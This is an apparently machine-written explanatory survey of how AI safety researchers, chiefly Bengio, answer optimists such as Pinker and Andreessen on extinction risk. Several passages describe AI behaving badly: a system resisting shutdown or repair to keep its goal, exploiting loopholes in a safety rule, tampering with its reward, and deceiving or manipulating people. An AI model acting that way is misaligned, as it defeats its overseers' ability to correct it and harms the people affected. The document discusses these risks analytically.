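# Written Replies by AI Safety Researchers to Optimist Objections

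## What do AI optimists object, and who writes the replies?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They have written replies to investors, engineers and scientists who think the field's most serious warnings are mistaken or exaggerated. An optimist objection is an argument that the dangers of advanced AI are unreal, remote, easily managed or outweighed by the benefits. People who raise such objections may still think AI is dangerous. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, accepts in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that AI has real dangers, but calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous".

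The warnings predate today's AI industry. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) count the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who raised the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The warnings reached a wide public in 2023. As Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in the largest AI experiments that March, and two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

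The latest round of this debate began on September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen attributes that autumn's burst of alarm largely to these two statements. Objections followed within days, and replies soon after.

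### The basic case for worry

Most of the replies defend the same four-step argument: developers may build very capable AI systems, those systems may pursue goals, the goals may be wrong, and people may be unable to correct them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as good as human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which some writers shorten to ASI, is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Both terms describe what a system can do, not whether it is conscious or thinks as people do. A common account of how AGI could lead to superintelligence goes back to Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier. The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, in the July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*,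 starts from a more modest assumption, an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

A system has a "goal" in this sense if it picks actions that make some outcome more likely, as a chess program picks moves that make a win more likely. It doesn't need to have desires. Safety researchers worry about the smaller aims that come along with almost any large one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish final goals, which an agent values for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values only as means. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same instrumental ones. Staying switched on helps with nearly any final goal, because a system that no longer runs cannot finish its task. Gaining resources and keeping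 its present goals unchanged also help with nearly any final goal.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The standard illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that, because he had not made an exception for his food. Current methods add another difficulty, because engineers design how an AI system learns rather than writing its behavior line by line. As Bengio points out, this makes it hard to rule out intentions that nobody deliberately put there.

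In ordinary engineering, a mistake of this kind is a nuisance, because someone can notice it, stop the machine and repair it. The last step of the argument is that this remedy may fail with AI. A system with the wrong goal and enough foresight has a reason to prevent the repair, which would keep it from reaching that goal, and a superintelligent system might well succeed. The result could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. (Some writers use the term more narrowly; Swoboda and colleagues reserve it for extinction.) *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped write, describes such a case in one of its two endings. As Pinker (2026) retells it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligence appears to be aligned and brings cures and wealth, then in 2030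 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have got in its way.

People could also use AI to build such weapons themselves. This could happen even if AI has no goals of its own, and many who reject the four-step argument accept this danger. Franzen, for example, worries less about AI killing humanity than about some humans using AI to oppress and kill others.

Every step contains a "may", so the argument by itself shows only that a catastrophe is possible. Some of its defenders claim much more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare called that thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

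Writers often state a p(doom), their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Alexander's, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three, has no date. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment nonprofit, spoke of even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, so his figure is conditional on AI reaching that level.

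A low probability estimate does not settle the dispute either. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at about 6 percent. One reader will think this nearly refutes the warnings, and another will think it justifies emergency measures. They disagree about the burden of proof, meaning which side must produce evidence before its view guides action. Bengio puts it on the optimists, arguing that with stakes this high, they need very strong evidence that there is nothing to worry about. Many optimists put it on those who warn of the risk, and ask where the probabilities come from.

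### What the objectors deny

The simplest way to sort the objections is by the step the objector rejects. An online *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts several dozen this way, and its compiler observes that many skeptics base their whole view on one point.

Some optimists deny that dangerous AI will come soon, or at all. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others doubt that "smarter than humans" means anything, because they see intelligence as many abilities that can't be ranked on a single scale.

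Other optimists accept that AI may become very capable but deny that it will have dangerous goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has likewise argued that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which comes from within the safety field, makes the more technical argument that a system could make a desired result much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about, the way a single-minded maximizer would.

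A third group expects machines to have goals and developers to get those goals right. They see alignment as ordinary engineering, in which developers improve their systems step by step, correct faults as they appear, and may soon have AI do much of the alignment research. A related view is that people could always step in later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to destroy them, and then turn the computers off.

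A person can accept all four steps and still object to slowing AI down, on the grounds that delay would do more harm than the danger. If AI will prevent car crashes and find cures, then slowing it down harms the people it would have helped. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told Elon Musk that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for speed in a 2023 essay.

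Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagree less over values than the tone of their debate suggests, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025). The researchers used several language models to break the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning diverged. They were looking for cruxes, points of disagreement that would change a person's conclusion if settled the other way. Their closest measure is the "root" disagreement, one that does not follow from another disagreement. On average, about 40 percent of the roots concerned what causes what, 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent present facts and 11 percent values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree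 on what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a failure.

These shares are rough, since language models did the classifying and one host chose the guests. But if they are even approximately right, evidence can help resolve much of the dispute, and readers can check arguments from 2016 or 2019 against what AI systems have done since.

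### Objections to the people who warn

Another family of objections challenges motives rather than any of the four steps. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three versions: that AI companies talk of extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from the harm those products already do, or to win rules that only large companies can meet. In September 2026, the accusation that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign also spread on social media. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation for reasons of their own, but conceded that many well-funded groups do spread the message about AI risk.

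Alexander answers mainly by pointing to when people raised concerns and which jobs they left. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Hinton left Google to speak about it, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but not that they are correct. Similarly, safety writers point out that the people who want to speed up AI often stand to profit from it, but that doesn't show those people are wrong.

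The objection that talk of extinction is a distraction comes largely from people who are not AI optimists. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards such talk as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and a 2023 *Nature* editorial complained that it draws attention away from the harm AI does today. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that extinction is a story the AI industry itself has imposed. A reply that answers an investor who expects AI to enrich everyone will not answer these critics, who usually want more regulation.

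Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction charge and found little support for it. In one of their cases, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Their conclusion seems fair on the evidence they cite, though one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the 2023 call for a pause.

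### Three forms of reply

The replies come as essays, question-and-answer collections and point-by-point rebuttals. In an essay, the writer chooses and orders the objections. Bengio's essay is among the most systematic. Russell's earlier essay, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), answers Ng, Zuckerberg, Pinker, LeCun and others by name, mostly quoting their own words. Russell responds to the argument from AI's benefits by saying that there will be no benefits if developers do not deal with the risks, much as the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power.

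A question-and-answer collection is a page, site or book supplement that lists common objections with a short reply to each. Yudkowsky and Soares published one online to go with their 2025 book. They explain in *Resources for Introduction* that readers don't need to read it all, but can look up the chapter that raised a doubt and submit questions that aren't listed. Campaign groups keep similar lists. ControlAI advises supporters in *Handling Common Reactions* on how to respond when someone says that all this sounds like science fiction.

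A point-by-point rebuttal answers the claims in one opponent's text in order. MIRI wrote one in 2017 in reply to a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. The newest large example is Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* of October 6, 2026, which began with a challenge to a public debate that Pinker turned down. Alexander quotes Pinker's four arguments in turn. The first is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can simply be scaled up. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that the case for worry needs nothing subtler than that. Alexander also reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate about whether larger models would be able to do the simple sums that GPT-3 failed. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

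One advantage of rebuttals over the other forms is that a named opponent can reply. Pinker did so at great length on November 23. Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher whose article Dafoe and Russell attacked in 2016, replied within their piece. He apologized for quoting a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump but conceded little else.

### Who writes them

Some of the authors are researchers. Bengio has chaired the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Russell directs a center at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on keeping AI under human control. MIRI's staff have worked on the alignment problem since long before the current AI boom, and its communications team put together the supplement to the book.

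Others are commentators, such as Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's newsletter goes through other people's arguments almost as soon as they appear, and *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the book's readers one by one. Dwarkesh Patel, best known for his long podcast interviews with AI researchers, also writes essays on the subject. Optimists sometimes object that such writers have never built an AI system. Pinker hasn't either, and credentials don't settle the question among people who have. Three scientists shared the Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, now spend much of their time warning about AI, while the third, LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried.

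## How does Yoshua Bengio's 2024 essay argue?

Bengio published the essay on July 9, 2024, after a year of public debates, many of them with LeCun. It opens with the basic case for worry and then answers thirteen kinds of doubter, each under a separate heading. Some doubters think that AGI is impossible or centuries away, others that it is possible but many decades off, that AI may match humans but never surpass them, or that such systems will be kind to us. Another group trusts companies to build only well-behaved AI and considers existing laws sufficient. Others want to speed up research rather than delay its benefits, fear that talk of catastrophe hurts work on present human-rights problems, or worry about a cold war between the United States and China. Still others expect treaties to fail, think it is too late to contain AI, or see open-source AGI as the solution. The last two groups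 call the worry a case of Pascal's wager or dismiss it for lack of reliable numbers.

Mowshowitz reviewed the essay within days in *AI #72* and noted that the doubters Bengio answers fall into two groups. Some say there will be no problem, while others accept the problem but say that doing anything about it would be too hard. Mowshowitz thought the essay very strong overall, and strongest against the first group. Its main argument addresses the first group. To people who despair of treaties or regulation, Bengio mostly replies that a difficult task can still be worth attempting.

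### The argument behind the answers

Bengio argues that companies are racing toward AGI and superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to make such a system behave morally, or even as its developers intend. If it turned against people, the loss could be total. Anyone who says there is nothing to worry about therefore needs very strong evidence, and he thinks the current arguments fall far short. Many of them, he writes, are the intuitions of people who feel certain but give no chain of reasoning. He concludes that society should take precautions while it remains ignorant, but not that catastrophe is likely.

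Bengio thinks control is only half of the problem. The other half is coordination, by which he means the politics of AI. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly could still help one person, company or government dominate everyone else. If the world could coordinate perfectly, it would not need to solve the control problem, because everyone could agree not to run the dangerous experiments. He thinks neither half is close to being solved.

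Bengio calls the lack of a method for controlling superintelligence an "indisputable fact", and there was still no such method more than two years later. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers AI systems that design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. AI companies have begun to pursue this. Conitzer argues that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, let alone a way to guarantee a good one.

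Not knowing how a superintelligence would behave is no reason to think that it would probably be hostile, or that it would probably be safe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, put the burden of proof on those who predict doom. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. It is fair to demand evidence from a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The demand has less force against Bengio, who claims only that nobody has ruled the danger out. He can defend that claim without showing that disaster is likely.

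Bengio asks optimists for a technical method of controlling superintelligence, with guarantees or clear scientific assurances that it would still work on a system far smarter than people. He also says that extinction scenarios deserve special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". No one could meet that standard today, however safe superintelligence might turn out to be, because it doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. An optimist can reasonably complain that the standard decides the debate in advance. A defender could reply that the people who want to build the technology are creating the risk, and that society already makes drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The comparison with medicines is a good argument for testing AI systems before release, but a weaker one when applied to systems that nobody can test yet.

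### What precaution costs

If advanced AI would have found a cure, delaying it causes deaths that matter as much as deaths from an accident, although nobody will ever know who the victims were. Rules can also do harm by concentrating power in a few licensed companies or by giving governments a reason to watch everyone. An optimist can therefore answer Bengio's demand for strong evidence of safety by asking for strong evidence that slowing down is safe.

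Bengio accepts that both the benefits and the risks of AI count. He argues that a breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a serious risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, so it may be better to cure cancer a little later. Rough arithmetic supports him up to a point. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a safety measure that delays it by a year would lead to 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would have prevented every death that year, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

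The calculation assumes that the delay lowers the risk. It might raise it, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead, and Bengio does not estimate how much any of his proposals would help. He also holds his proposals to a lower standard than his opponents' claims, requiring very strong evidence from optimists but only that treaties be "an important avenue to explore". Stakes this high can justify exploring a treaty on little evidence, but they are not evidence that a particular treaty would make anyone safer.

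It seems more reasonable to demand stronger evidence for measures that cost more or do more harm. Research into controlling AI is cheap and harms almost nobody, so even a small risk justifies it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the basic argument for ai safety*, makes a short version of Bengio's case and supports little more than such research. It argues that a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent investigation and investment in precautions. One commenter objected that companies, governments and universities already spend heavily on the subject, and the argument doesn't establish how much would be enough. Stricter measures, such as forbidding developers to publish their models, need a better estimate of both the danger and the benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the two by asking how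 high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth, a question that requires numbers from both sides.

Bengio discussed the downsides of precaution more fully a year earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023). One of its imagined doubters fears that restricting access to the most capable AI would curb people's freedom and leave fewer good systems to fight a rogue one. Bengio replies that only systems nobody has shown to be safe need restricting. Another doubter fears a government that makes everyone wear a camera around their neck to ensure that no one triggers extinction. Bengio answers that authoritarian rulers care mainly about their own power and have few checks on their mistakes, so protecting democracy also lowers the risk from AI. In the same answer, he proposes requiring people to register in person for any internet account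 that lets them act online. He offers this as a defense of democracy, though many people would consider it one of the downsides of precaution.

### Why companies and laws may not be enough

Some optimists trust the market and the courts to keep AI companies careful, since a company whose AI harmed its customers would lose them and face lawsuits. Bengio answers in stages. He begins with the companies' incentives, arguing that safety and profit often align but not always, and cites fossil fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He adds that when a risk is very uncertain, developers find it easy to persuade themselves that they will solve the problem in time.

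The AI researcher David Krueger made the economic point more sharply in a comment on a debate between Bengio's and LeCun's sides. He argued that protection from extinction is a common good, so companies will supply too little of it. If a company spends a billion dollars to prevent a worldwide disaster, nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Lawsuits do not correct this, because after the worst outcomes there would be no one left to sue.

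Law is supposed to close the gap between private profit and public safety, but corporate lawyers look for loopholes. When legislators patch one, the lawyers look for another. Bengio expects a superintelligence to be better at finding loopholes than any legal team, and he doubts that people would get many chances to patch the rules.

He then applies the same reasoning to the instructions that developers give an AI, which include a main goal (G) and a safety rule (S). Nobody can write down completely and formally what an AI must never do, so S will be an approximation, probably in ordinary language, with more than one possible reading. If the system cannot achieve G while respecting every reading of S, one solution is to find a reading that permits G.

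Suppose G is to halve a hospital's waiting list by December and S says that no patient may come to harm. The system schedules more operations if the hospital has idle surgeons. Otherwise, it might strike off people who failed to answer a letter, since they arguably no longer count as patients. This shortens the list and, on that reading, harms no patient. A more capable system can consider more plans and more readings of S, so it will find loopholes that the people who wrote S never thought of. As G becomes harder to achieve, fewer plans satisfy every reading, and the pressure to use a loophole grows.

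A system that learns from a reward signal might find a loophole that lets it take control of the signal itself, which researchers call reward tampering. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away, and so would have a self-preservation goal that nobody gave it. Persuasion, deception and hacking could also be useful steps toward a harmless-looking G.

In the FAQ, Bengio addresses the objection that a system clever enough to find such loopholes would also know what its authors meant. He replies that understanding what people want is different from doing it. Tax lawyers know what the legislature intended, but they work for the client. The argument assumes that the AI will likewise put G first and treat S as an obstacle. If developers could train a system to care about the purpose of S, it would report that it could not shorten the list safely. Bengio's argument therefore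 shows that a written rule is not enough to make an AI safe. It does not settle whether training can make a system care about the rule's purpose, and evidence from real systems bears on that question.

The reasoning is also a problem for Bengio's own remedy, because a new law would be as imprecise as an old one. He partly recognizes this and favors broad principles instead of rigid rules, so that the regulator is free to adapt. His example is the US Federal Aviation Administration. Such a regulator would mostly have to outwit companies, which is easier than outwitting a superintelligence, but it would need to act before anyone built one.

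### Pascal's wager and the missing numbers

Some optimists think that warnings about extinction work in the same way as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because a believer may gain infinite happiness and an unbeliever risks infinite loss. Decision theorists usually weigh a possible loss by multiplying its size by its probability, so an infinite loss with any probability above zero outweighs every finite consideration. This reasoning would let anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome demand any sacrifice.

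Bengio agrees that it would be bad reasoning to act on a tiny probability of an infinite loss, but denies that he relies on it. He says the probability is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5 percent. The loss also doesn't have to be infinite, because advanced AI could do a great deal of unacceptable harm short of extinction. With moderate probabilities and finite losses, ordinary decision theory applies.

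Later forecasts support the point about lesser harms. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent. A comparison group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 70 percent. Most of the forecasters were thinking of cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and the case for preparing for those does not depend on Pascal's wager. But the risk of such events does not justify every measure that people propose against extinction.

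The Pascal's wager objection fails if 5 percent is anywhere near right. The essay's last section addresses people who distrust all such figures. Bengio concedes that the only figures available are opinions, because nobody has a model of future science, society and politics that can be run many times over, as climate scientists run theirs. He would trust the 5 percent "to some extent", much as one trusts economists' long-term predictions, because experts' intuitions draw on knowledge they may not be able to spell out. But he would not base policy on it alone. The rest of the case has to rest on unquantified reasoning about what could happen if someone built a superintelligence with dangerous goals.

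The FAQ usefully distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study the details rather than ignore the scenario. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a risk without a probability estimate as though its probability were very low. Still, the essay's last two sections are in tension, because Bengio uses the survey to show that the risk is far from tiny, then admits that the survey deserves only partial trust.

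### What the 5 percent measures

The figure comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and a minority of very high ones raised the mean.

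Changing the survey's wording shifted the answers but did not eliminate the concern, although critics sometimes suspect that the wording produced the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that it assigned respondents at random to three versions of the question, and that the median for each was either 5 or 10 percent. On a related set of questions, Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Bengio's own estimate was higher than the median. In 2023 he spoke of a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

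It is unclear whether AI researchers' intuitions deserve the weight Bengio gives them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little of the basic ideas of AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. If many respondents had never considered why a system might resist correction, their median estimate is weak evidence of how likely that is. The true figure isn't necessarily higher, though, since people who choose to study a danger were probably worried about it beforehand.

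Newer forecasts fall on both sides of 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. The question excludes a loss of control without deaths and includes disasters that most of humanity would survive, so the answers do not directly update the 2023 result. They do show that people's estimates depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to advance. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about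 3 percentage points.

Current and former employees of the leading companies have given much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak out, so their estimates cannot be taken to represent their colleagues' views. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new, broader survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could favor that policy while thinking extinction improbable.

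*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers. Since such models learn from what people have written, we can learn more from their answers about the written debate than about the danger.

None of these results suggests that the risk is vanishingly small, as in Pascal's wager. But they also give little reason to prefer an estimate of 5 percent to one of 2 or 20 percent, so a policy that makes sense only near 20 percent needs support other than a poll.

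### The 2023 FAQ and its formula

Bengio's FAQ takes the form of a dialogue. It puts 22 questions in the voice of someone who sees no reason to worry, and Bengio replies to each. It says more than the later essay about unplugging a dangerous AI, isolating it from the internet and the threat of a surveillance state, and less about China and corporate incentives. It also tries to do what the essay says nobody can do reliably, which is to put a number on the risk. Before reading the dialogue, readers estimate the probability of four events, and at the end Bengio asks them to do so again. All four assume that regulation does not change in any important way:

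- **A:** Within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone instructs such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, perhaps with a strong goal of preserving itself.
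- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defenses protect humanity from catastrophe.

The probability of catastrophe is then

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is 1 minus the chance that B does not happen times the chance that C does not. If a reader sets PA at 0.5, PB at 0.5 and PC at 0.4, the middle factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The chance that a superhuman AI arrives and someone uses it for catastrophic ends or loses control of it is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent. If the reader sets PD, the chance that defenses hold, at 0.8, the risk of catastrophe is 7 percent. Raising PD to 0.98 lowers the risk to 0.7 percent.

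Two people can therefore agree about everything except the defenses and still reach estimates that differ tenfold. Neither has much evidence, because no one has yet had to defend against such a system. The formula helps show where they disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

The formula also treats B and C as independent, which they probably are not. Cheap and poorly guarded AI would make both deliberate misuse and careless instructions more likely, so the two would tend to happen in the same futures. In that case the chance of at least one is lower than 0.7. However B and C are related, that chance must lie between 0.5, the larger of their two probabilities, and 0.9, their sum. The table shows how much this changes the result with PA still at 0.5.

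| How B and C relate | Chance of B or C | Risk if PD = 0.8 | Risk if PD = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C happens only when B does | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Independent, as in the formula | 0.7 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Never both | 0.9 | 9% | 0.9% |

The error is small compared with the uncertainty about defenses. A more serious gap is that A covers only AI that a midsize company could afford. If only governments and the largest companies could afford to build superhuman AI, A would be false and the formula would give a risk of zero, although one of those owners could still misuse the AI or lose control of it.

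Bengio recommends polling experts and averaging the product over their answers, which gives the more worried experts a great deal of influence. If half the experts arrived at 7 percent and half at 0.7 percent, the average would be 3.85 percent, more than five times the lower figure.

He also says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. That is correct if everyone with access is equally likely to cause B or C, independently of the others. Under that assumption, a thousandfold cut in the number of users reduces the 0.7 in the example to about 0.0012, a nearly 600-fold reduction. But misalignment may come from the way developers train a system, in which case every copy has the fault no matter who uses it, and limiting access does much less to prevent harm from misalignment than from malicious use. If the restriction lowers PB and leaves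 PC at 0.4, the risk falls only from 7 percent to 4 percent.

### Critics and later changes

Reviewers have objected most, from opposite directions, to what the essay says about open-source AI, which Bengio thinks may become too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz considered this the weakest of the answers, because stronger and clearer arguments against full openness were available. Tang (2026), in *A Critique of Yoshua Bengio's Case for AI Safety*, a blog post adapted from coursework, finds the call for humility compelling but asks whether a closed group of state-approved companies would be any safer. This applies the earlier objection about the downsides of precaution to a particular measure. In the essay, Bengio responds to this concern by proposing that such companies accept outside interests on their boards and let trusted researchers inspect their code. This would help only if the outsiders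 had the power to stop a project.

Mowshowitz also thought that Bengio often went to great lengths to be respectful and to avoid seeming overconfident. Because of this caution, a critic cannot refute the essay by showing that catastrophe is unlikely, but readers also get little sense of which danger Bengio considers most probable.

After publishing the FAQ, Bengio added a 23rd question, about how software without a body could threaten anyone. He answers that it could attack computer systems over the internet and pay or persuade people to act for it. He later turned from answering doubters to proposing a design, and in a 2025 article for *TIME* he called for a "Scientist AI" built to reason honestly about the world rather than to act in it. Sans, in *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology*, objected that the article compares AI development to a car speeding through fog without explaining what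 the car is made of, who built it or why it is moving.

The proposal develops an idea from the FAQ, where Bengio was already quite confident that developers could make a superhuman AI safe and useful if it only answered questions and had no goals of its own. He also gave the main reason for doubt, which is that someone could write a simple program that repeatedly asks such a system what to do next and carries out the answers, as the tool Auto-GPT had already done with ChatGPT.

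## How did safety writers answer the venture capitalists' case for speed?

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) made the best-known case for building AI as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He published the essay on June 6, 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

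### Andreessen's case

Andreessen starts from the claim that smarter people do better at almost everything, from staying healthy to settling conflicts, and that human intelligence produced modern science and prosperity. He concludes that machines that add to it should improve nearly everything people care about. He expects every child to have an endlessly patient tutor, every scientist to have a tireless collaborator, and fewer people to die in wars because generals will get better advice. He considers developing AI and spreading it widely a moral obligation.

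He then considers five fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He says the fear about jobs rests on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Machines make goods cheaper, he argues, so people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. On inequality, he argues that the owners of a technology earn the most by selling it to everyone. He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. In response, he proposes enforcing existing laws and giving the same technology to the people who defend against criminals and terrorists.

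His main argument that AI won't cause extinction is that it is code, which people own and control, and that it wants nothing because it is not alive. He also calls the warnings unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. In his view, those who give the warnings mostly reply that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

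Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers," which refers to two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States. Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers made money from the ban. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would protect them from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to curb the big banks but left them larger than before. He also counts professional AI risk researchers as bootleggers, because they are paid to worry about AI. He says the movement as a whole has become an apocalypse cult.

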